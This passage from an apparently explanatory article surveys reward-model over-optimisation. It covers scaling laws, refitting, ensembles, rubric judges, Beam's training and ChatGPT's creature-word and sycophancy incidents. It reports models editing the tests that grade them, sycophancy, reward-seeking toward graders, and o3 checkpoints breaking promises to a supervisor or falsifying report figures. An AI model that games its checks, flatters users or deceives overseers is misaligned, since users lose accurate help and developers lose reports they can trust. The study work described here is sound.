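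These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now old, but other experiments have found curves of the same general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure, the formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the results but did not remove the decline. However, coefficients fitted in one setting don't apply in another, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns against fitting a single law across experiments with different tasks, evaluators and measures.

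### Proxy size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly the same for all proxy sizes while β fell smoothly, so the extra parameters mainly reduced the later decline in gold score. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

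Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, since with fewer they were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons brought an improvement, while training four times on the same ones did not.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one and tested it with newer models, a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They assume that gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that the gain in gold reward can't exceed

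$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

*K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The second limit arises because comparisons provide no information about responses they don't cover. The policy can do no better than the best covered response, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

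The highest gold score rose roughly with √(log *M*) as the number of comparisons, *M*, went from 600 to 300,000. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), 500 times as much data would increase it by only 40%. The data clearly ruled out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*, but for the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) and log *M* fit almost equally well.

The theory also suggests that the permitted KL divergence should grow with log *M*, so a hundred times as many comparisons would allow about 4.6 more units of divergence. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-*N* selection and an exponential reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy by reinforcement learning or use human preferences.

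The KL penalty had a surprisingly limited effect in the original experiments. Gao and colleagues normally set it to zero. When they varied it, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. At equal divergence, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, so the gap between the two was wider.

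The penalty therefore determined where on the curve a run ended but didn't change the curve itself. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. A penalty can still be useful, because ending near the peak is better than ending far beyond it, but a developer who doesn't know where the peak is can't tell which penalty to choose.

### How over-optimisation relates to amplification

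Training moves probability towards whatever the proxy scores highly, including things it scores more highly than they deserve. Over-optimisation begins when this movement starts to cost more gold reward than it gains. For the optimum under a KL penalty, with tilt strength *s* and proxy reward *r*, the relation is exact. The average of any quantity *f* changes with *s* at the rate

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(f,\, r)$$

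where the covariance is taken over the current policy's answers. If *f* is 1 for answers with a gremlin and 0 for the rest, the formula gives the change in the gremlin rate. If *f* is the gold reward, it gives the change in quality. A habit grows while its own covariance with the proxy is positive, and over-optimisation sets in when the gold reward's covariance with the proxy turns negative.

Suppose answers about the laptop have two independent traits. Half of them identify the real fault, which adds 1 to both the proxy reward and the gold reward. Their strangeness is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each point of strangeness adds 0.5 to the proxy reward but subtracts 0.1 from the gold reward, because users find the gremlins slightly distracting.

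| Tilt strength | Answers that identify the fault | Mean strangeness | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.5 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.5 | 1.74 | 0.24 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 5.0 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

Both traits increase at first, and the answers get better because the useful trait adds much more to the gold reward than the strange one subtracts. But once nearly every answer identifies the fault, only strangeness can still raise the proxy reward, and strangeness keeps increasing at the same rate. The gold reward peaks at a tilt strength of about 2.9. At 10, the answers are no better overall than before training, although almost all of them now identify the laptop's fault.

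Strangeness grows from the beginning, long before the gold reward falls, so a growing habit doesn't mean the gold reward has passed its peak. If users didn't mind the gremlins at all, strangeness would grow just the same but the gold reward would never fall, so there would be amplification without over-optimisation.

The gold reward can also fall without the model developing any habit that a reader would notice. Suppose there are 200 small quirks, such as a slightly overconfident phrase or a missing qualification, each present in half the answers independently of the others. Each adds 0.02 to the proxy reward and subtracts 0.02 from the gold reward. At a tilt strength of 10, every quirk rises from 50% to only 55% of answers, but together these increases lower the average gold reward by about 0.2.

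Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a real version of the two-trait example. They used an AI judge's ordinary score as the clean reward and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen trait. The four traits were particular words, a particular format, blessings and self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on two sets of tasks, giving eight combinations of trait and task set.

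In six of the eight combinations, the model began to exploit the bonus, and the proxy reward then kept rising while the clean reward stalled or fell. The exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, and in five of the six runs the trait spread rapidly over the next 100 steps. In the other two combinations the trait never spread, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its rarity in the model's answers. The long delay, the rapid spread and the two failures all fit the growth equation, though the bonus was far larger than the gremlin's 0.04.

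Traits that accompanied good answers spread sooner. On instruction-following tasks, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers early in training, and the model began to exploit them at step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and the model began to exploit it at step 478. A trait can thus spread sooner because it accompanies useful behaviour, like the gremlins in playful answers. With only six runs, differences in how common or difficult the traits were could also explain the order.

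The bonuses also differed in how much they hurt performance. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. Training with a bonus for favoured words raised the score only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

### Random errors and heavy tails

A proxy doesn't have to favour any particular trait to mislead training. Suppose its score is the gold reward plus random noise, both with normal distributions and independent of each other. An answer with an outstanding proxy score then probably owes part of it to luck. Gao and colleagues show that the expected share of real quality in the excess score is

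$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the variances are equal, half of any improvement in the proxy score is real. The proxy therefore overstates the gain, but the gold reward keeps rising with it. The decline in the experiments must therefore have another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that the proxy fails on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in that data.

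Noise can do more harm if extreme errors are more common than under a normal distribution, as Kwa and colleagues argued in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Suppose, for example, that the chance of an answer's error exceeding *t* is 1/*t*². A policy could behave like the reference model 99.9% of the time and otherwise choose answers with errors above 10,000. One answer in 100 million has such an error, so the KL divergence is at most 0.001 × log(10⁸), or about 0.018. Yet the average proxy reward rises by at least 10, and the gold reward doesn't change because the errors are unrelated to quality.

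If the errors are even larger and the answers containing them even rarer, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, so a KL penalty gives no protection. If the errors are instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.018 allows them to raise the average score by at most about 0.19.

The calculation shows that such a policy exists, but training would have to find those rare answers before it could reinforce them. Over-optimisation can also happen without heavy tails. The AI judges described below give scores between 0 and 1, which rules out enormous errors, yet gold scores still fall. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues more generally that the result of training depends on how accurately the proxy scores high-quality responses, and that average accuracy over all responses can hide errors on these.

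### Refitting the reward model

If a reward model fails on answers unlike its training data, one remedy is to collect new comparisons of the answers the policy now writes. Suppose the first reward model overrates answers that mention gremlins. The trained policy mentions them more often, people compare its answers with and without gremlins, and the next reward model can learn to score those mentions lower.

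Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with a smaller version of the synthetic set-up. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies usually had 70 million and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose between them, a new proxy was trained on those choices, and PPO optimised a policy against that proxy for 6,000 steps.

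Refitting the proxy helped a lot. In the first round, the gold score dropped below its starting value once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence, however the researchers combined comparisons from different rounds. Training the proxy on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

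The starting point of each round was just as important. Going back to the original SFT model every time was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the last policy, the average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Using the same way of sampling comparisons but returning to the SFT model brought an improvement in every round. Starting partway between the old and new policies brought improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most didn't recover.

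Wolf and colleagues blame the loss of variety for the failure to recover. As with the declining formats in *Echo Chamber*, training seldom samples the rarer answers that it would have to reinforce. The new reward model also gets few useful comparisons. If 50% of answers contain a gremlin, about 500 of 1,000 random pairs will have a gremlin in only one answer. At 99%, only about 20 pairs will, and only those pairs give the new reward model a direct comparison between gremlin answers and plain ones. Going back to the SFT model restores the variety.

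Gao and colleagues had predicted a benefit from refitting but did not test it. If a policy covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages with a new reward model for each, and α and β stay the same, their formula predicts an additional gold score of β*d* log *k*. With the invented coefficients above, four stages would raise the score at *d* = 7.4 from about 1.5 to 3.5. Gao and colleagues assumed that each stage continues from the last policy, which was the choice that did worst in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues. But Wolf and colleagues ran each round long enough to over-optimise, whereas Gao and colleagues divided one fixed distance into short stages. The two results are compatible if refitting helps only when it happens before the gold score has passed its peak.

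Refitting doesn't remove a preference that the labellers share, so the loop continues. Refitting could also restart a loop that an earlier round had stopped. If one round nearly eliminates gremlins and the next reward model learns only from the newest answers, its training data will include almost no comparisons involving gremlins, and it could overrate them again. The advantage of keeping all the comparisons fits this explanation, but it could also come from having more data.

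### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that the models make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) examined this idea in the synthetic set-up. Developers can average the scores or, more cautiously, use the lowest one, so that an answer gets a high reward only if every model scores it highly.

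Averaging reduces only the errors that the models don't share. If five models have equally large and independent errors, the variance of their average error is a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is still 84% of a single model's. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share a bias towards gremlins, and then even the lowest of their scores is too high. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

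Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds, whose training data differed more. With proxies of 70 million parameters, averaging was no better than using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest score gave results close to those of training one model on all the comparisons. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists ensembles among the prevalent defences against over-optimisation.

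### AI judges with rubrics

Many developers now score open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This score is easier to inspect than a single number from a reward model, but it is still a proxy for answer quality.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to different medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. With science questions the decline was steeper, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. Late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headings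 and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by randomly removing some of each rubric's criteria at every step and scoring all rollouts of a prompt on the same remaining criteria. A template that satisfies one criterion then gets no reward in steps where that criterion is missing. With about half the criteria removed, the average gold score between steps 400 and 600 rose from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. Peak scores hardly changed, and scores still fell after the peak, but by less.

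Another method, which gave more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differed, did slightly worse than the unchanged rubric. This weighting enlarges the reward gaps between rollouts, so it could make training reinforce a shortcut faster once it appears in some of them. These results come from one run per condition.

A more accurate judge reduces reward hacking more. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then measured how many of the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit were unanimously rejected by a panel of three leading models. In medicine, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

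When judges wrongly gave credit, they accepted answers that met only part of a criterion (36% of cases), assumed content that the answer never stated (35%) or accepted something merely related to what the criterion asked for (29%). These proportions barely changed during training, even as the number of errors grew. The pattern resembles the example with 200 quirks, in which no single fault accounts for the loss, but the match is imperfect because the answers also became much longer, which is easy to notice.

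### When the gold judge is also a model

In all these experiments, the gold reward is the output of a model or a panel of models. Among the selected answers to the riddle, a pothole got the highest gold score, 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge. If the gold and proxy rewards share a mistake, the experiments count it as quality. Gao and colleagues give correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to human judges.

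Yang and colleagues correctly argue that a constant bias in the gold judge can't explain their results, since it would shift the whole curve without making it turn down. However, the gold judge might score templates lower than people would. Its error would then grow as templates became more common, and the curve would turn down too early. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such a changing error from the two curves alone.

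The choice of gold measure can even change which model is judged better. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three models compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the same model before training. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding.

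Developers also rarely measure a gold reward while a model trains. The stronger judge used by Yang and colleagues cost 20 times as much as the training judge, and human experts cost more still. For a released chatbot, developers may get a better measure only when users complain, as happened with GPT-4o, discussed in the next section.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks while the policy is learning what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But the panel scored answers with the rubrics, so a developer can't use the signal to find what the rubrics leave out.

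## Records from real training runs and released chatbots

Few developers publish how often a habit appeared during a commercial model's training. The most detailed quantitative record is Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Before training began, the company's developers used a version of the growth equation to forecast how reinforcement learning would change a model. OpenAI has published measurements from a training run of its reasoning model o3, and accounts of two habits, creature words and flattery, that reached ChatGPT users.

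### Forecasts for Beam

Beam is a language model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection AI trained two versions of it, one for coding and reasoning and one for conversation, safety and following instructions, and then merged them. The forecasts concern the conversational version.

Other researchers had concluded that SFT settles most of a model's safety-related behaviour. The Beam developers agreed that behaviour after SFT was a useful guide, but they found that reinforcement learning could still change a behaviour's frequency dramatically. They got better forecasts by combining the starting rate with the reward gap:

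$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,p(1-p)$$

Here *L* is the log-odds of the behaviour, *p* is its rate, and *g* is the reward gap in units of the standard deviation of rewards within a group. The constant κη describes how far one batch moves the model under a given training recipe. This is the growth equation for two behaviours, with the gap rescaled because GRPO divides advantages by that standard deviation. The sign of the gap still determines whether the behaviour spreads or declines.

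The developers measured *p* and *g* before the first update by scoring a few dozen groups of rollouts. They fitted κη to one completed run and reused the value for the others. Suppose a habit with a gap of half a standard deviation rose from 20% to 30% of answers over 100 batches, which makes κη about 0.029. Another habit that starts at 5% with a gap of 0.3 standard deviations should then take about 660 batches to reach 10%. If its gap were −0.3, it would fall only to about 3.3% in the same time, so a rare behaviour is slow to disappear as well as to spread.

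The main test concerned the reward itself, for which the developers used a companion equation:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

*R* is the average reward and σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. The reward stops rising once all rollouts for a prompt receive the same reward. Beam's reward had separate components for goals such as accuracy and following instructions. Across 318 runs, the equation's predicted gains for these components correlated with the actual gains at 0.79.

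For comparison, the developers predicted the gains from the pass@*k* ceiling alone, which is the score the starting model would reach if only the best of *k* attempts at each task counted. The ceiling shows how much the model could improve using only what it can already do. Its correlation with the actual gains was 0.46. Squaring the correlations shows that the equation accounts for about 62% of the variance in the gains and the ceiling for about 21%.

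A correlation doesn't show that the predictions were the right size, because it would be the same if every prediction were twice as large. If the runs differed in length, the equation also had an advantage over the ceiling, because the equation takes time into account. The runs came from one company and probably shared much of their data and code, so they amount to fewer than 318 independent tests.

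The two equations also assume different growth laws. Under the replicator equation, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards. GRPO's division turns that variance into a standard deviation, which gives the reward equation. The behaviour equation follows the ordinary gradient, under which rare successes spread much more slowly. If 1% of rollouts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the behaviour equation implies that the average reward rises only about 2% as fast as the reward equation predicts. The 318 runs therefore support the idea that differences in reward drive the change, but they don't test the long wait before a rare habit starts to spread quickly.

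Reflection AI reports that the equation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions. The developers plotted predicted rates against the rates that automatic graders detected, but did not publish how many forecasts were right or wrong. They used the forecasts to choose filters and reward changes meant to reduce habits such as template-heavy answers and unnecessary formatting.

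These forecasts only work for a behaviour that somebody has already named and that appears in at least a few dozen groups. They also assume a constant gap, so they would be too high for a habit that loses its advantage as plain answers disappear, such as the gremlins that merely accompany playfulness.

Reflection AI compares the large changes it saw with results from a project by Aria Wong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, apparently the paper from that project, describes two settings in which the small model Qwen3-4B learns to exploit its reward. In one, the model can overwrite the tests that grade its code, and in the other, it earns part of its reward by being sycophantic in medical conversations. According to Manifund's *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, the computing for the project cost about $7,900, and another user of the code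 says it replicates. Outside researchers can therefore repeat experiments of this kind, which they can't do with a run the size of Beam's.

### Other changes during Beam's training

Some of Beam's training tasks included a simulated user who left out necessary details, so the model had to ask for them. After this training, the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and Reflection AI added penalties to reduce them.

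The developers also saw reward-model over-optimisation. To make conversations more helpful, they had a reward model compare each of Beam's answers with a fixed answer to the same prompt. Under their first recipe, scores on a separate test peaked early, then collapsed as Beam exploited the reward model. Scores levelled off early under the second recipe and rose throughout training under the third. At the end, human raters preferred Beam to GLM-5.2, a competing model, in 56.3% of comparisons, close to the 56.5% predicted by the developers' automatic judge. Most of the synthetic experiments on over-optimisation did not check their results against human raters.

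Every two weeks, people rated answers from the latest checkpoints. At first, their overall preference depended most on how fully an answer covered the question. With later checkpoints, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more, possibly because thorough answers had become normal and no longer stood out. A reward model trained only on the early ratings would have kept favouring thoroughness as strongly as before.

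Reflection AI also deliberately raised the starting rate of a behaviour before reinforcing it. The developers wanted Beam to decline to answer when it didn't know a fact, but the model rarely declined, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reinforce. They first ran SFT on examples in which about two thirds of the answers were refusals of this kind. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, declining earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0. Confident errors on new questions became less common, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed about the same.

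The coding and reasoning version lost variety in its final answers but not in its reasoning. In the final answers, the average surprise per token (the negative logarithm of the token's probability) fell from 0.25 to 0.06 nats, equivalent to a rise in typical token probability from 78% to 94%. In the reasoning, it rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.69 nats. The average over all tokens also rose, so a developer who tracked only that figure would have missed the loss of variety in the final answers. The mix of tasks changed five times during the run, so the reward may not be the only cause of these changes.

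### Sensitivity to the grader during o3's training

A model can earn reward by doing what its developers intended or by working out what the grader will accept. The second approach can earn reward in almost any task, so reinforcement learning could strengthen it even though no reward is designed to encourage it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking. They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and they tested whether reward-seeking grew during a training run of o3.

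As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both approaches produce the same answers. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader:

1. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as articles, memos and style guides, about a fictional world. In one version of this world, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones.
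2. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of an o3 checkpoint on these documents.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used double quotation marks.

If a copy uses double quotation marks more often when the grader, rather than the users, supposedly prefers them, its behaviour depends more on the grader's supposed preference than on the users'. The researchers taught the preferences through fine-tuning because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test. They gave the two parties opposite preferences because, in early experiments that taught only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

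The researchers applied the procedure to four checkpoints from early to late in the run. They used three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which served as a control. For each choice, they tested every pair of parties in both directions, which required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the shift towards the grader's preference grew during training, whichever party opposed the grader. The shift changed little when the grader wasn't involved, as when users and the leadership disagreed, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to every party's preferences.

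The increase was clear on short programming tasks and on a test about broken promises. It was smaller, and the evidence was mixed, on two of the other main tests, one with ethical dilemmas and one with longer programming exercises.

Højmark and colleagues also created a conflict over honesty, because quotation marks matter little. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set reversed these roles.

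| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by almost 70. Both checkpoints broke the promise often before this fine-tuning. Either set of documents sharply reduced the early checkpoint's rate, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty. But the late checkpoint stayed near its original rate when it believed that the grader rewarded completion. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report, gave a similar pattern.

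To check the method, the researchers trained copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please the grader, users or the leadership. The method identified the right party for the copies trained to please the grader or the leadership. The copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, which the researchers attribute to the original model's leaning and to weak training.

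They also examined models from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, that had learned to pass programming tasks by editing the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style on one matter rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, it rose from 2 to 15. They compared each model before and after this training, but not with one given the same amount of reinforcement learning on tests it couldn't edit. The increase could therefore come from learning to cheat or from reinforcement learning in general.

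The o3 results fit the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies whatever earns reward, but they don't test the growth equation. Nobody measured the reward gap between rollouts that targeted the grader and those that didn't, and the study covers only one run. The results might also arise because later checkpoints recall facts about the grader more readily. In one published example, the late checkpoint recalled the grader's preference for single quotation marks but not the leadership's opposite preference, so it wasn't choosing between two preferences it had recalled. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations, including better learning from the documents and longer reasoning, and found that none adequately explained the results.

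Counting open references to the grader would have missed most of the change between the two o3 checkpoints. Both reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts on tests meant to bring out reward-seeking. Neither checkpoint had safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers announced in the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that they had made their synthetic documents public, so others can try the method on open models, though not on the o3 checkpoints.

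### Creature words in ChatGPT

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. It published no absolute rates, so the rise in "goblin" could be from 4 to 11 uses per million answers or from 4 to 11 per thousand.

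The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they clustered in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The model had standing instructions to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor when users chose Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared almost 80 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

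The instructions alone might explain this, because a model told to be playful will probably use more playful metaphors. To look for an effect of training, OpenAI had its coding agent, Codex, compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the difference in scores or the number of datasets, so nobody outside the company can use the growth equation to calculate how fast the habit would spread.

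The reward applied only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, but creature words also appeared in ordinary answers. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared with and without the instructions during training, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The absolute increase would still have been much smaller in ordinary answers. If mentions doubled from 2% to 4% of Nerdy answers, for instance, they might have doubled from 0.025% to 0.05% of ordinary ones.

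Spill-over between prompts would produce roughly this pattern. If shared weights raise the logit of "goblin" by the same amount everywhere, the word's probability rises by the same factor wherever it is rare. A habit can then spread to every kind of conversation but be noticeable only where it was already common.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers. The drop doesn't show that the model itself had changed. Nerdy answers had contained two thirds of the goblin mentions, so replacing them with ordinary answers would have cut mentions by about two thirds even with the same weights.

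GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI searched its SFT data and found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It later identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI's explanation is that the reward made playful outputs with creature words more common, developers reused some of those outputs for SFT, and the next model started with a stronger habit of using such words. That would connect the loop within a training run to the loop across model generations.

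The rise in GPT-5.5 doesn't prove this explanation, because the model began training before OpenAI had found the cause. Its reinforcement learning may also have included the Nerdy reward, in which case the habit could have grown again during the run even if the SFT data was clean. The table separates OpenAI's measurements from the conclusions OpenAI drew.

| Step | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
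| The reward favours creature words | Higher scores in 76.2% of datasets | The preference for a playful style explains the higher scores |
| The words spread under the Nerdy instructions | Rising mention rates during training | The reward caused the rise |
| The words spread to other answers | Nearly the same relative rise without the instructions | The habit transferred from Nerdy training |
| The next model inherits the habit | Creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data and more frequent use by GPT-5.5 | Reused model outputs caused the increase |

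OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered examples containing them from its training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added a line against creature words to the standing instructions in Codex, where employees had noticed the habit during testing. It also published a command that lets users remove the line. Such an instruction suppresses the words in one product without changing the model's weights.

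### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model sycophantic enough to endorse harmful ideas. Four days later, in the first of two post-mortems, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI announced that it had restored an earlier version. The company had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that OpenAI used signals such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers and relied too much on short-term feedback.

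In its second post-mortem, from early May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's tests before the release gave mixed results. The offline evaluations, run on prepared prompts, looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide the release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) summarises the main lesson as that companies need to test for personality problems as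 rigorously as for any other safety risk.

The A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward, because both depended on what users liked in the short term. If users enjoy flattery, it raises both the training reward and the test result. The expert testers were closer to a gold measure, but their doubts were subjective, and OpenAI had no measurement to weigh against the favourable scores.

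An added reward can reverse the direction of training. Suppose agreeing with a mistaken user lowers the main reward by 0.1 but raises the reward from user ratings by 0.2. If ratings make up 20% of the total, agreement has a reward gap of −0.04, and training makes it less common. At 40%, the gap is +0.02, and training makes it more common. The direction reverses when ratings pass a third of the total, even if neither reward changes.

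OpenAI's update is better evidence for the effect of changing the reward than for a feedback loop. OpenAI changed the rewards, and the new model was more sycophantic. Reinforcement learning presumably strengthened agreement step by step, but OpenAI published no agreement rates measured during training. It also gave no evidence that sycophantic answers from one model had entered the training data of the next. A single round of best-of-*N* selection under the new reward could in principle have pushed answers in the same direction without any loop.

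### How much the records can establish

Companies decide what to publish about their own failures, and they publish most readily when the failure is already public. Willison (2025), a software developer who comments on language models, called OpenAI's first post-mortem "relatively thin". He found its publication more notable than its content, and he had already heard from several journalists looking into the story. The creature-word account contains far more measurements, but it too began with complaints about the model.

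This selection makes some figures less surprising than they look. ChatGPT uses tens of thousands of different words, and some will become much more common from one release to the next for various reasons. OpenAI measured "goblin" because somebody had noticed it, so a large rise was likely. An equal rise in an ordinary word such as "typically" might never have prompted an audit. The audit of rewards is better evidence. OpenAI had already traced the words to the Nerdy personality when it found that the Nerdy reward favoured them, and chance is unlikely to explain both findings.

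Neither ChatGPT case includes a second run with the same starting model and data but without the suspect reward, which would establish the cause. OpenAI changed the reward after it found the creature words, but it changed the data at the same time, and in a later model. Among the commercial records, Reflection AI's forecasts come closest to such a comparison, because the developers predicted how different reward functions would affect the same behaviour and then observed the effect. The controlled experiments described earlier fill part of the gap. Barzdukas and colleagues showed that a trait can spread because it accompanies rewarded answers, and something very similar probably happened with the creature words in a widely used product.

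Some readers will see the goblins as confirming an old warning about optimisation, that a system trained on a measurable target may learn something that merely correlates with it. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that was supposed to learn to collect a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Similarly, OpenAI's developers wanted playfulness and also got mentions of goblins. On this view, the result was harmless only by luck. The growth equation contains only the reward gap and the starting rate, so a habit of overstating confidence could spread in the same way and would be much harder to find with a word search.

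Others will see this as a minor defect that OpenAI fixed. A goblin in a metaphor doesn't make an answer wrong, and OpenAI concedes that a single one can be charming. The company traced the habit to a particular reward, withdrew that reward, filtered the data and built tools for similar investigations. Ordinary software also has bugs that remain until users report them, and it can still be corrected.

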